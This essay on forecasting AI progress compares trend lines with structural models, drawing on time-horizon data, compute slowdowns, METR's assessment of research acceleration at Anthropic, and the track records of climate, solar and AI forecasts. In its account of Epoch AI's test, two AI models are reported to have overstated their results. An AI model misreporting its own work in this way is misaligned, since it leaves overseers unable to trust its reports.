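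Claims about the shape of progress depend on the scale. The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted has an inflection in June 2025 only when plotted in minutes. On a logarithmic scale the same curve bends downwards from the beginning, with no inflection, and on the scale *ln*(*h*/(*L* − *h*)) it is a straight line. "The inflection has passed" is therefore a claim about minutes, and someone who prefers another scale can deny it without disputing the data. But if new models stop beating old ones, the curve goes flat on every scale that keeps the models in order.

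Lewis argues that the time horizon is only loosely linked to economic value, even though employers pay for labour by the hour. Horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and early 2026, while the effect of AI on software engineers' speed, as measured in METR's studies, went from a 20% loss to a gain of about 20%, with many caveats. He would rather address each practical question with its own evidence, such as incidents and insurance premiums for cybersecurity, or unemployment for jobs. However, those figures respond late and have many causes besides AI, which makes them harder for forecasters to use.

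This problem affects structural models more than short trend forecasts. The AI Futures Model assumes that each doubling is easier than the last, which depends on the relative size of the steps, and nobody can yet measure that. Kwa's smaller model uses the share of research work that AI can do, which at least has a natural zero and limit. But that share also depends on choices about how to divide research into tasks and how much weight to give each one.

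## What happens to a trend when its causes change

A trend can end for reasons that don't show up in past scores. The doubling time of AI time horizons depends on how fast companies buy chips, how much more they can gain from the latest training methods, and how much AI helps with the research. When one of these changes, the old doubling time was measured under conditions that no longer hold.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relation fitted under one policy regime may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the regime changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Governments were then using models fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. In the data from the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be lower in years of higher inflation, so it seemed that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But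 firms and workers in those years expected prices to be fairly stable. Once they came to expect inflation, they raised prices and wages to match, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

The structural models Lucas criticised were the large economic models of the time. They had many equations, but economists had fitted them to behaviour under the old policies. Adding causes to a forecast therefore helps only if the equations still hold after the causes change. The equations of physics do, so weather forecasting is a good place to see how much such equations help.

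### Forecasting weather that breaks records

Meteorologists can forecast the same days with a model fitted to past weather and a model built on physics, then compare the results. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They tested the models on weather more extreme than anything in the AI models' training data.

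The researchers divided the globe into grid cells and used a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2017. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, the lowest temperature and the strongest wind. They counted anything in 2020 beyond these values as a record, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so the number of independent events is much smaller.

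Over all the weather of 2020, the three AI models mostly did better than HRES. Only Pangu-Weather did worse on temperature, and all three did better on wind at nearly every lead time. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days and shrank beyond five days.

The AI models also consistently forecast temperatures that were too low during record heat and too high during record cold, and they predicted too few records overall. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES slightly underestimated heat and wind records, but by far less than the AI models did.

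Testing only on days when a record fell could have unfairly favoured HRES, because a model that forecasts extremes too often looks good when its false alarms are left out. The researchers repeated the comparison on events where the forecast broke the record, whether or not the weather did, and HRES still did better. It also did better in 2018, a year with a different pattern of warming and cooling in the Pacific.

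There are exceptions, such as the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, which GraphCast predicted well, possibly because its training data included similar storms elsewhere. The preprint *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) suggests that developers could train AI models on extremes simulated by physical models, so that fewer real events would lie outside the training data.

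An AI trend line has no such cap, and its values keep rising for as long as someone extends it, but only at the rate of progress in its past data. Good average accuracy in ordinary conditions was no guide to accuracy on record days. Similarly, a trend line's success during years of steady investment is weak evidence of how well it will predict progress in a year when investment changes. The study gives less support to structural models of AI progress, whose equations are not based on physical laws.

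### What slower growth in compute would do

Compute is the easiest cause to include in a forecast, because companies plan their spending years ahead. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out how the time horizon would respond if compute grew more slowly. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also require compute. Their equation for algorithms is the one used in the feedback models, with experiment compute in place of research effort.

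When experiment compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency settles at a growth rate *λ*/*β* times as high. If training compute and experiment compute grow together, then

growth of time horizon = *ε* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of compute

where *ε* is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute, with the algorithms held fixed. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of training bigger models, and *λ*/*β* is the indirect effect through better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *ε* at about 0.45 and cite a figure of 0.95 for *λ*/*β* at OpenAI. Multiplying these out gives 0.45 × 1.95 = 0.88, so each doubling of compute should come with a little less than one doubling of the time horizon. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon, and the doubling time becomes twice as long.

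Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons rose at nearly the same rate. This is weak evidence for the equation, because any two quantities that grow exponentially look proportional on a logarithmic chart, whatever the cause. Whitfill and colleagues therefore ran a test that did not depend on dates. They compared time horizon with training compute within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which used the same algorithms at several sizes. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope fitted all 30 data points well (*R*² = 0.91, or 0.95 after correcting for how efficiently the developers had used their compute). The points levelled off slightly at the top, and the researchers don't consider the result decisive.

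The effect of a slowdown depends heavily on when it starts. The table below starts from a 27-hour time horizon and a 3.6-month doubling time and shows what happens if compute growth halves.

| When compute growth halves | To a working month (167 hours) | To a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9 months | 22 months |
| After one year | 9 months | 33 months |
| Immediately | 19 months | 45 months |

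In the middle row, AI passes the working month before the slowdown begins. There are 3.3 doublings in the first year, which leaves 2.9 to reach the working year. At 7.2 months each, those take another 21 months.

Whitfill and colleagues projected OpenAI's compute from the company's own spending forecasts, as the news site The Information reported them in 2025, and assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the past rate. On these figures, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and then more slowly. A one-month time horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and the same horizon at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than a simple extrapolation implies. Allowing for the slight levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data lengthens the delays, for example from two years to seven for a one-week horizon.

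These dates are based on the old seven-month doubling time. At the latest pace, public models would reach a one-month horizon in 2027, before OpenAI's spending growth was due to slow, so the slowdown would delay only longer horizons.

The calculation also assumes that compute limits research more than labour does, which rules out AI speeding up its own development merely by doing more of the work. Including human researchers changes the result only slightly. In a rough calculation, halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. Including AI researchers could change the result a great deal, because their numbers and skill grow with the software.

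Longer lead times are a reason to expect slower growth in compute. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. A company can rent a few thousand chips within days. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a very large data centre with its own power plant takes two to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors like to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next, so a delay in one also delays those that follow. At OpenAI's growth rate at the time, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would have been built around 2030, but Epoch estimated that longer lead times would push it back to about 2035. Epoch also noted that training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave training a larger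 share of their existing chips.

Revenue growth, by contrast, has accelerated. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. More revenue pays for more chips, but it doesn't shorten the time it takes to build a factory.

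### Whether reinforcement learning was a one-off boost

Time horizons began doubling about twice as fast in 2024, while compute kept growing three- to fourfold a year. Under Whitfill and colleagues' equation, time horizons shouldn't have sped up without faster growth in compute, so something else must have changed. Early in 2026, the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* gave the most common explanation, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and developers reward the attempts that succeed. Developers used this training to produce the first reasoning models.

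At first, reinforcement learning used only a small part of the training budget, so developers could increase it much faster than the budget grew. Suppose it starts at 1% of training compute and its share rises tenfold each year. It would reach 10% after one year and 100% after two, and from then on it could grow only as fast as total compute. The post predicted that growth in time horizons would begin slowing in 2026 and return to one doubling every seven months in 2027.

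The boost would still leave a lasting gain. Two years at 3.5 months per doubling would produce almost seven doublings, compared with about three and a half at the old rate. Time horizons would end up roughly ten times as long as on the old trend, which would put AI two years ahead.

METR's results from 2026 don't show the predicted slowdown. Its November estimate of 3.6 months per doubling is about the same as the pace the post called temporary. Comparisons between individual models give slower, inconsistent rates. Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and going from there to 27 hours by November means one doubling every eight months. Starting from Opus 4.5, released the previous November with a time horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, gives one every five months. Neither figure is very reliable, because the error bars on both models are enormous and METR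 changed its tasks in between. One commenter on the post thought that 80% time horizons had already returned to their earlier slope after o3.

The prediction isn't due until the end of 2027. Even if the fast pace lasts until then, the explanation could still be right, because a second cause may have taken over as the gains from reinforcement learning shrank. The post's author allowed for this, noting that progress might accelerate instead if AI speeds up research inside AI companies.

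### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had to guess at that second cause from public benchmarks and company statements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed attempt to measure it from inside a leading company. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. The data covered unreleased models, which METR did not ask to try.

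Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR fitted one slope to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores since, and the second was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This result depends a good deal on unreleased internal models, each of which METR dated from when most Anthropic staff could start using it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could still be described as showing a single jump with no lasting change in pace. The newer internal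 models make that reading much harder to defend.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions, including others about the distribution of task difficulty. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. This is the problem of unequal units again. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the later rise look larger.

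Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises two explanations that METR offers for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The lower figure may be the safer starting point for forecasting the whole industry.

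Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was protecting details that could help other developers go faster. METR could say where a redaction mattered but not what had been removed, and it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Outsiders can therefore debate the slope of the index, but they can't check most of the evidence that persuaded METR.

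Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August the company had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July.

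### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Knowing that a trend has sped up helps a forecaster mainly if the cause is also known. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the extra speed by October 2026, perhaps 80%. This was a subjective guess, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. If the guess is right, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast.

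AI still seems to help mostly by letting people get more done. One researcher told METR that the team used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. According to METR, AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although staff saw early signs of this. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

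A 12-fold gain for each person and a twofold gain for the company are compatible, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Capability grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If compute supplied between a third and a half of the earlier growth and hasn't sped up, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double.
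2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in algorithms, which is about six- to ninefold. Cotra widens this to between four and nine because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain.
3. Faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so labour has to rise further to keep the new pace going. This brings the figure to perhaps tenfold.

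The agreement with the staff polls is encouraging, but METR considered the polls, in which people voted with emoji, very loose evidence. Cotra also calls her figure very uncertain.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges the second step. A company whose researchers suddenly produce many more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but experiments use compute too. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

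labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI triples effective labour and the company triples its research compute. Progress then triples, and on a logarithmic scale labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives AI about 44% of the acceleration, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

The argument rests on what Anthropic had reason to do, and evidence of what it did would be much stronger. But how long the faster pace can last depends partly on its cause. If most of it comes from AI, each better model could speed up work on the next. If much of it comes from extra chips, it will run into the delays in building data centres and chip factories that Epoch described. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic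 redacted the details of that analysis as well.

### Google DeepMind's steady index and Epoch AI's test

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

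The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements can be true, although the second sounds like a reversal of the first. A company needs more research effort as ideas get harder to find, and AI could be supplying it. AI would then be a major cause of progress even if the index kept rising at its old rate. It's also possible that the lab sped up during the autumn, or that Kavukcuoglu, in an interview about new products, gave AI more credit than the company's measurements would support. An updated index would be better evidence on this than another interview.

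The difference between the two companies may be real, perhaps because Anthropic uses AI more heavily in research or had more room to speed up after a slow period. Or the two indexes may measure different things. In either case, acceleration at one company does not establish that the whole field is accelerating, which is another reason to take METR's 1.4 seriously.

Epoch AI tested part of this question directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results are weak evidence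 of an ability to invent one.

The result is consistent with METR's account of AI as a fast assistant that cannot yet do the most important parts of the research alone, though it comes from only one task and the companies have since released stronger models. It counts against forecasts in which AI has already replaced human researchers, but not against a twofold speed-up, which could happen with people choosing the ideas and AI doing the coding.

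### How far to extend the line

Forecasters can extend a trend until they expect an input or a feedback to change enough to alter the slope. How large that change must be depends on how uncertain the forecast already was, because a small change in pace can't be distinguished from the ordinary errors, while a large one soon exceeds them.

The random-walk formula from the case for trend lines can be used to estimate roughly when a line stops being useful after its causes change. If, as before, one year's shock has a standard deviation of one doubling and the record covers three yearly changes, the typical error after *τ* years is √(*τ* + *τ*²/3) doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the line rises by 3.3 doublings a year. If the true pace halves, the line overshoots by another 1.7 doublings each year, and it stops being useful once the total overshoot exceeds the typical error.

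| Change in the pace | Line remains useful if the change starts now | If the change starts in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% slower | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |
| Half as fast | 5 months | 26 months |
| Twice as fast | 1 month | 17 months |

A forecast counts as "useful" here only in the sense that the change in the rate adds less error than the forecast already had. A change of less than about 17% never exceeds the existing error, because three years of data leave the rate uncertain by at least that much. Larger shocks would lengthen the times in the table, but only because they would make the forecast less accurate to begin with. A forecast stops being useful sooner after a speedup than after a slowdown, since doubling the pace adds 3.3 doublings a year and halving it removes only 1.7.

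A change in slope takes time to show in the scores. If the ECI went from rising 14 points a year to rising 28, the best score after four months would be about five points above the old trend line. Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by that much, so a gap of that size could come from a single release. Chip orders, the share of compute used for reinforcement learning, and measurements from inside the companies can show a change earlier.

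Two forecasters can apply this rule in December 2026 and stop at very different dates. One who trusts DeepMind's steady index and expects compute growth to halve around the beginning of 2028 could extend the 3.6-month trend for checkable software tasks until about the beginning of 2029. Another who takes METR's assessment as a sign that the pace of research will double again by mid-2027 should stop then. This second forecaster must expect a speed-up beyond the one METR measured, because recent models already include some of the benefit of AI's help. Several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's assessment. Either of the two can still publish a number for later dates, but should state the assumed compute growth and feedback strength so that readers can see which condition the number depends on.

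## How past forecasts of both kinds have turned out

A forecast can be wrong because of its inputs or its method. Suppose a woman calculates how deep a bath will be in ten minutes, and a child then turns up the tap. Her answer will be wrong, but if she repeats the calculation with the actual flow and gets the right depth, her equations were sound. If the new answer is also wrong, she probably made a mistake about how fast the bath drains.

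Climate scientists have checked their old projections in this way. AI forecasters have had fewer chances to do this because few of their forecasts have reached their target dates.

### Seventeen climate projections and the emissions that followed

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 global temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten matched the observations within statistical uncertainty.

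The researchers then asked how many projections would have matched observations if the modellers had known future emissions. They couldn't rerun models from the 1970s, so they divided each model's projected warming by the increase in forcing it had assumed, and compared this ratio with the observed ratio. Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from 1.5 units of extra forcing, and the world then warmed by 0.6°C after only 1.0 unit. The projection was 50% too high, but both ratios are 0.6°C per unit, so the model was right about how much temperature responds to forcing. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections matched.

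The best-known example is a 1988 projection by James Hansen's group at NASA. Its middle scenario overestimated warming by about 50%, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many of the industrial gases that damage the ozone layer, which countries had agreed to restrict only the year before.

Ten of the projections were right as dated predictions and 14 as conditional ones, in Lorenz's terms. The earliest are the most impressive because the world had warmed little or not at all for about 30 years before 1970, so a trend line drawn then would have missed most of the later warming.

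The record is smaller than it looks, though, because the 17 projections came from 14 models, and three of the projections are different scenarios from Hansen's 1988 paper. The real forcing is also uncertain, especially the cooling effect of air pollution, which makes the second test easier to pass.

### Where trend methods did better

Over shorter periods, statistical methods have sometimes performed about as well as climate models. In *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*, Fildes and Kourentzes (2011) found that standard statistical methods fitted to past temperatures performed strongly compared with a model from Britain's Hadley Centre when forecasting temperatures up to a decade ahead.

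Fildes and Kourentzes also ran encompassing tests, which check whether one forecast contains useful information that another lacks. The tests showed weaknesses in the climate model's forecasts, and its forecasts for individual regions were even worse. They recommended combining the climate model with statistical methods, because it included a physical structure that those methods lacked.

This result is consistent with the good record of long-range projections. Natural variability accounts for around half of the uncertainty about a region's climate over the next decade, and a model of greenhouse warming does little to predict it. There is also less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because two ten-year forecasts made a year apart cover nine of the same years.

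Structural models failed much more clearly in forecasting the cost of solar power. Energy researchers use integrated assessment models, which link the economy, energy and the climate, to project which technologies the world will adopt and what they will cost. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections from these models of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020.

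| | Fall in cost per year | Total fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
| Upper limit of all the projections | 6% | 46% |
| What happened | 15% | 80% |

Extrapolating the trend in solar costs did much better than the models. Costs had been falling for decades, and the modellers had to assume that the decline would nearly stop. Many of their models set a minimum cost and limited how fast solar power could grow. These assumptions reinforced each other. Costs fall as manufacturers gain experience, so a model that limits how many panels people install also limits how cheap the panels become.

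Hausfather's test would be hard to repeat here, because the errors were not confined to an outside input like emissions. Putting in the real number of panels would have helped, but a model with a cost floor still could not have predicted costs below it. Solar power is also a favourable case for trend extrapolation, because few technologies have improved so steadily for so long. One of the researchers, Farmer, had earlier tested trend forecasts on 53 technologies and used solar panels as his example.

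The S-curve that put the inflection point of AI progress in June 2025 failed in much the same way, when new models passed its ceiling within months. Its failure is a reason for caution about adding a ceiling to a model because fast growth seems implausible.

### Early contests on AI benchmarks

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI benchmark scores from the forecasting platform Hypermind, with prize money for accuracy. He reviewed the first year's results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

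| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Best actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something V2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images that someone has altered to fool the AI) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, although such ranges should miss only about one result in ten. Progress was faster than the forecasters expected on everything except the altered images. Steinhardt reported that his own predictions had been even more conservative, and he suspected that most machine-learning researchers would also have done worse than the forecasters.

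The mathematics result shows how much a forecast's apparent accuracy can depend on a release date. Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, within days of the deadline. If Google had waited until July, the same forecast would probably have looked much less wrong.

Forecasts for the second year were better. Steinhardt found that he and the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, were well calibrated, but the Hypermind forecasters again underestimated progress.

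Forecasts for 2025 also missed in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses forecasts collected by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. The median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly close. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the forecasters expected 88% by the end of the year and the best model scored 81%. They did much worse on revenue, expecting the leading AI companies to earn about half of what those companies actually earned.

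### Forecasts of the time horizon at the end of 2026

Cotra made one of the clearest trend forecasts in January 2026. The longest time horizon METR had then measured was just under five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the 2019–2025 trend to the end of 2026 gave a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster than the long-run one. She gave a 20% chance that the figure would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40.

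A few weeks earlier, a METR researcher had informally polled about a dozen colleagues. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Interpolating between these two estimates on a logarithmic scale gives a median of about 22 hours. This was well above the seven-month trend, and at least one reader of the results found it surprisingly high.

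In March, after METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, Cotra decided she had been much too cautious. The task set included 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. AI agents had also written a working C compiler and done other well-specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra now guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them.

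METR's November figure for the best public models was 27 hours.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Prediction | Compared with 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR staff, late 2025 | Median of about 22 hours | 19% too low |
| Long-run trend, as Cotra gave it | A little under 20 hours | At least 26% too low |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours (15 to 40) | 11% too low |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours | At least 3.7 times too high |

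Cotra's January forecast has done better than her March one, although she had more information in March. Her March guess was close to what the fast trend implied, since a time horizon of 12 hours in early February, doubling every 3.6 months, becomes about 96 hours by the end of December. The 12 hours was METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, but the 95% interval started at only 5.3 hours. The pace implied by her January median would have put the best model in February at about 6.5 hours, which is inside that interval, so Opus 4.6 was weaker evidence against the January forecast than it seemed. Cotra warned at the time that she didn't take the 12 hours literally, but her estimate still rose by a factor of four.

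However, the 27-hour figure is not a simple refutation, because METR measured it on its new suite of longer tasks, while Cotra's forecasts referred to the kind of task in the old suite. METR considered the old suite unreliable above 16 hours, and nobody knows what the same models would have scored on an extended version of it. The staff in the poll had foreseen this problem and gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer.

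The level is uncertain too. If the new suite has errors in human times as large as those ErnestScribbler considered, the true figure could be from 12 to 62 hours. That range extends past both ends of Cotra's January interval but stays below 100 hours. A company could also release a better model in the few weeks left of 2026.

An accurate forecast of the time horizon can also be a poor guide to how much useful work AI can do. METR found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge all of their work than when a program checks the answer. In March Cotra questioned how much long time horizons matter, since most projects that take people months consist of many shorter tasks. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size if other AIs divided up the work. She thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because dividing up a six-month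 project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task. But if it works even partly, the difference between 100 hours and 1,000 will matter less than it appears to from the trend line.

### Biological anchors and the speed of better algorithms

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, the best-known structural forecast of AI progress, gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the model was largely sound but that one bad input made its forecast badly wrong.

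The post relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the inputs in Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's estimates for 2020 to 2025. Both modellers were close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. They didn't account for companies running each training job for longer. Their largest error was on algorithms, which they expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch's estimate is 200%, or a tripling every year. Altogether, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

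The post estimates that human-level AI would need about twelve factors of ten more effective compute than GPT-3 had in 2020. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the arrival date depends on that rate and the size of the gap.

| Inputs | Growth in effective compute | Years to cover twelve factors of ten | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson assumed | 3.6-fold a year | 22 | 2042 |
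| Corrected for physical compute only | 4.7-fold a year | 18 | 2038 |
| Corrected for algorithms only | 8.3-fold a year | 13 | 2033 |
| Corrected for both | 10.7-fold a year | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's own date was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth to slow. Correcting only the figure for algorithms removes nine of the ten years between the top and bottom rows of the table. Crox's more careful version, which puts Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, gives 2030.

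Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress, partly because researchers can directly optimise for a simple benchmark but not for transformative AI. According to the post, even the study's figure was too low, because matching an old system is an easy task on which researchers have already found most of the improvements. If Cotra had used the unadjusted 68%, the date in the table would have been about 2038, which is still late.

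Cotra's distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. One reason is that her model used single values for the rates at which algorithms and chips improve. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticised this, arguing that treating the rates as uncertain would have widened the range of dates. He also expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed.

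Readers of Astral Codex Ten disputed whether a single number caused the error in Cotra's forecast. One suggested that social pressure may have shaped her conclusion, and that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. When she shortened her timelines in 2022, she listed about five changes, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. She attributed the changes mostly to further thought and discussion, not to events.

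The post's author replied that she had little freedom to choose, because the image study was the only suitable one available. But the 2022 list shows that other reasonable settings would have given earlier dates, so her reply doesn't fully answer the objection. There is also no direct evidence of social pressure, and that explanation is hard to test because it could fit almost any forecast.

A more basic difference is that Hausfather's test used measured emissions and compared the results with observed warming, whereas Crox used estimated inputs. Progress in algorithms is especially hard to estimate. In simple simulations, if the developers with the most compute also tend to have better or worse algorithms, comparing their models can misstate the rate of progress by up to a factor of four. No one has observed the arrival date either, so the post judges the corrected forecast by how well 2030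 matches what people now expect, and many of those people use the same estimates of compute and algorithms. Although the forecast's inputs were wrong, it is therefore too early to conclude that its structure was right.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, included many specific predictions so that they could be checked later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

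| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | It reached 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion by the end of 2025 | It reached about $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation rises from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025 | It was $500 billion in October |

They considered most of the non-numerical predictions to be on pace. For example, the scenario described AI agents in 2025 as impressive in demonstrations but unreliable, and used by few people outside coding and research.

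In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which began 21 months after the scenario was published. At a pace of 65%, those 21 months become 32, so this phase would start around December 2027 and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo point out that this assumes a constant pace, while they expect growth in compute and staff to slow. Their structural model includes those slowdowns and puts the phase between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

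The overall grade depends on how the graders combine the results. Averaging across categories gave between 58% and 66%, but treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the lower figures were a better guide.

METR's 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of an April 2025 forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published curve, which contained an error. A reader who relied on the published graph would have expected faster progress than occurred, even though the underlying model predicted the pace well.

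The AI Futures Project later said that AI 2027 had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research at AI companies in early 2025. When the scenario appeared, METR had not yet published its study in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. The project put the speedup in late 2025 at about the level it had originally estimated for early 2025. It thought this made the grade "arguably" too harsh, since the speedup did grow over the year. But anyone who used the scenario to predict the speedup in late 2025 would still have overestimated it.

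In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase reflects faster progress in 2026, but the graders also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the inaccurate one on SWE-bench, and late-2025 predictions about compute. Dropping old predictions makes sense when estimating the current pace, but it means the two grades aren't directly comparable.

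The scenario's story for mid-2026 was less accurate. It described the Chinese government bringing the country's AI projects together and making compute a high priority. The graders saw no sign of this, although the predicted gap of about six months between the best American and Chinese models was close to their estimate of seven. The least accurate numerical prediction was about how much the public thinks about AI. The survey the graders had chosen showed no progress, and they wondered whether they should have picked a different measure.

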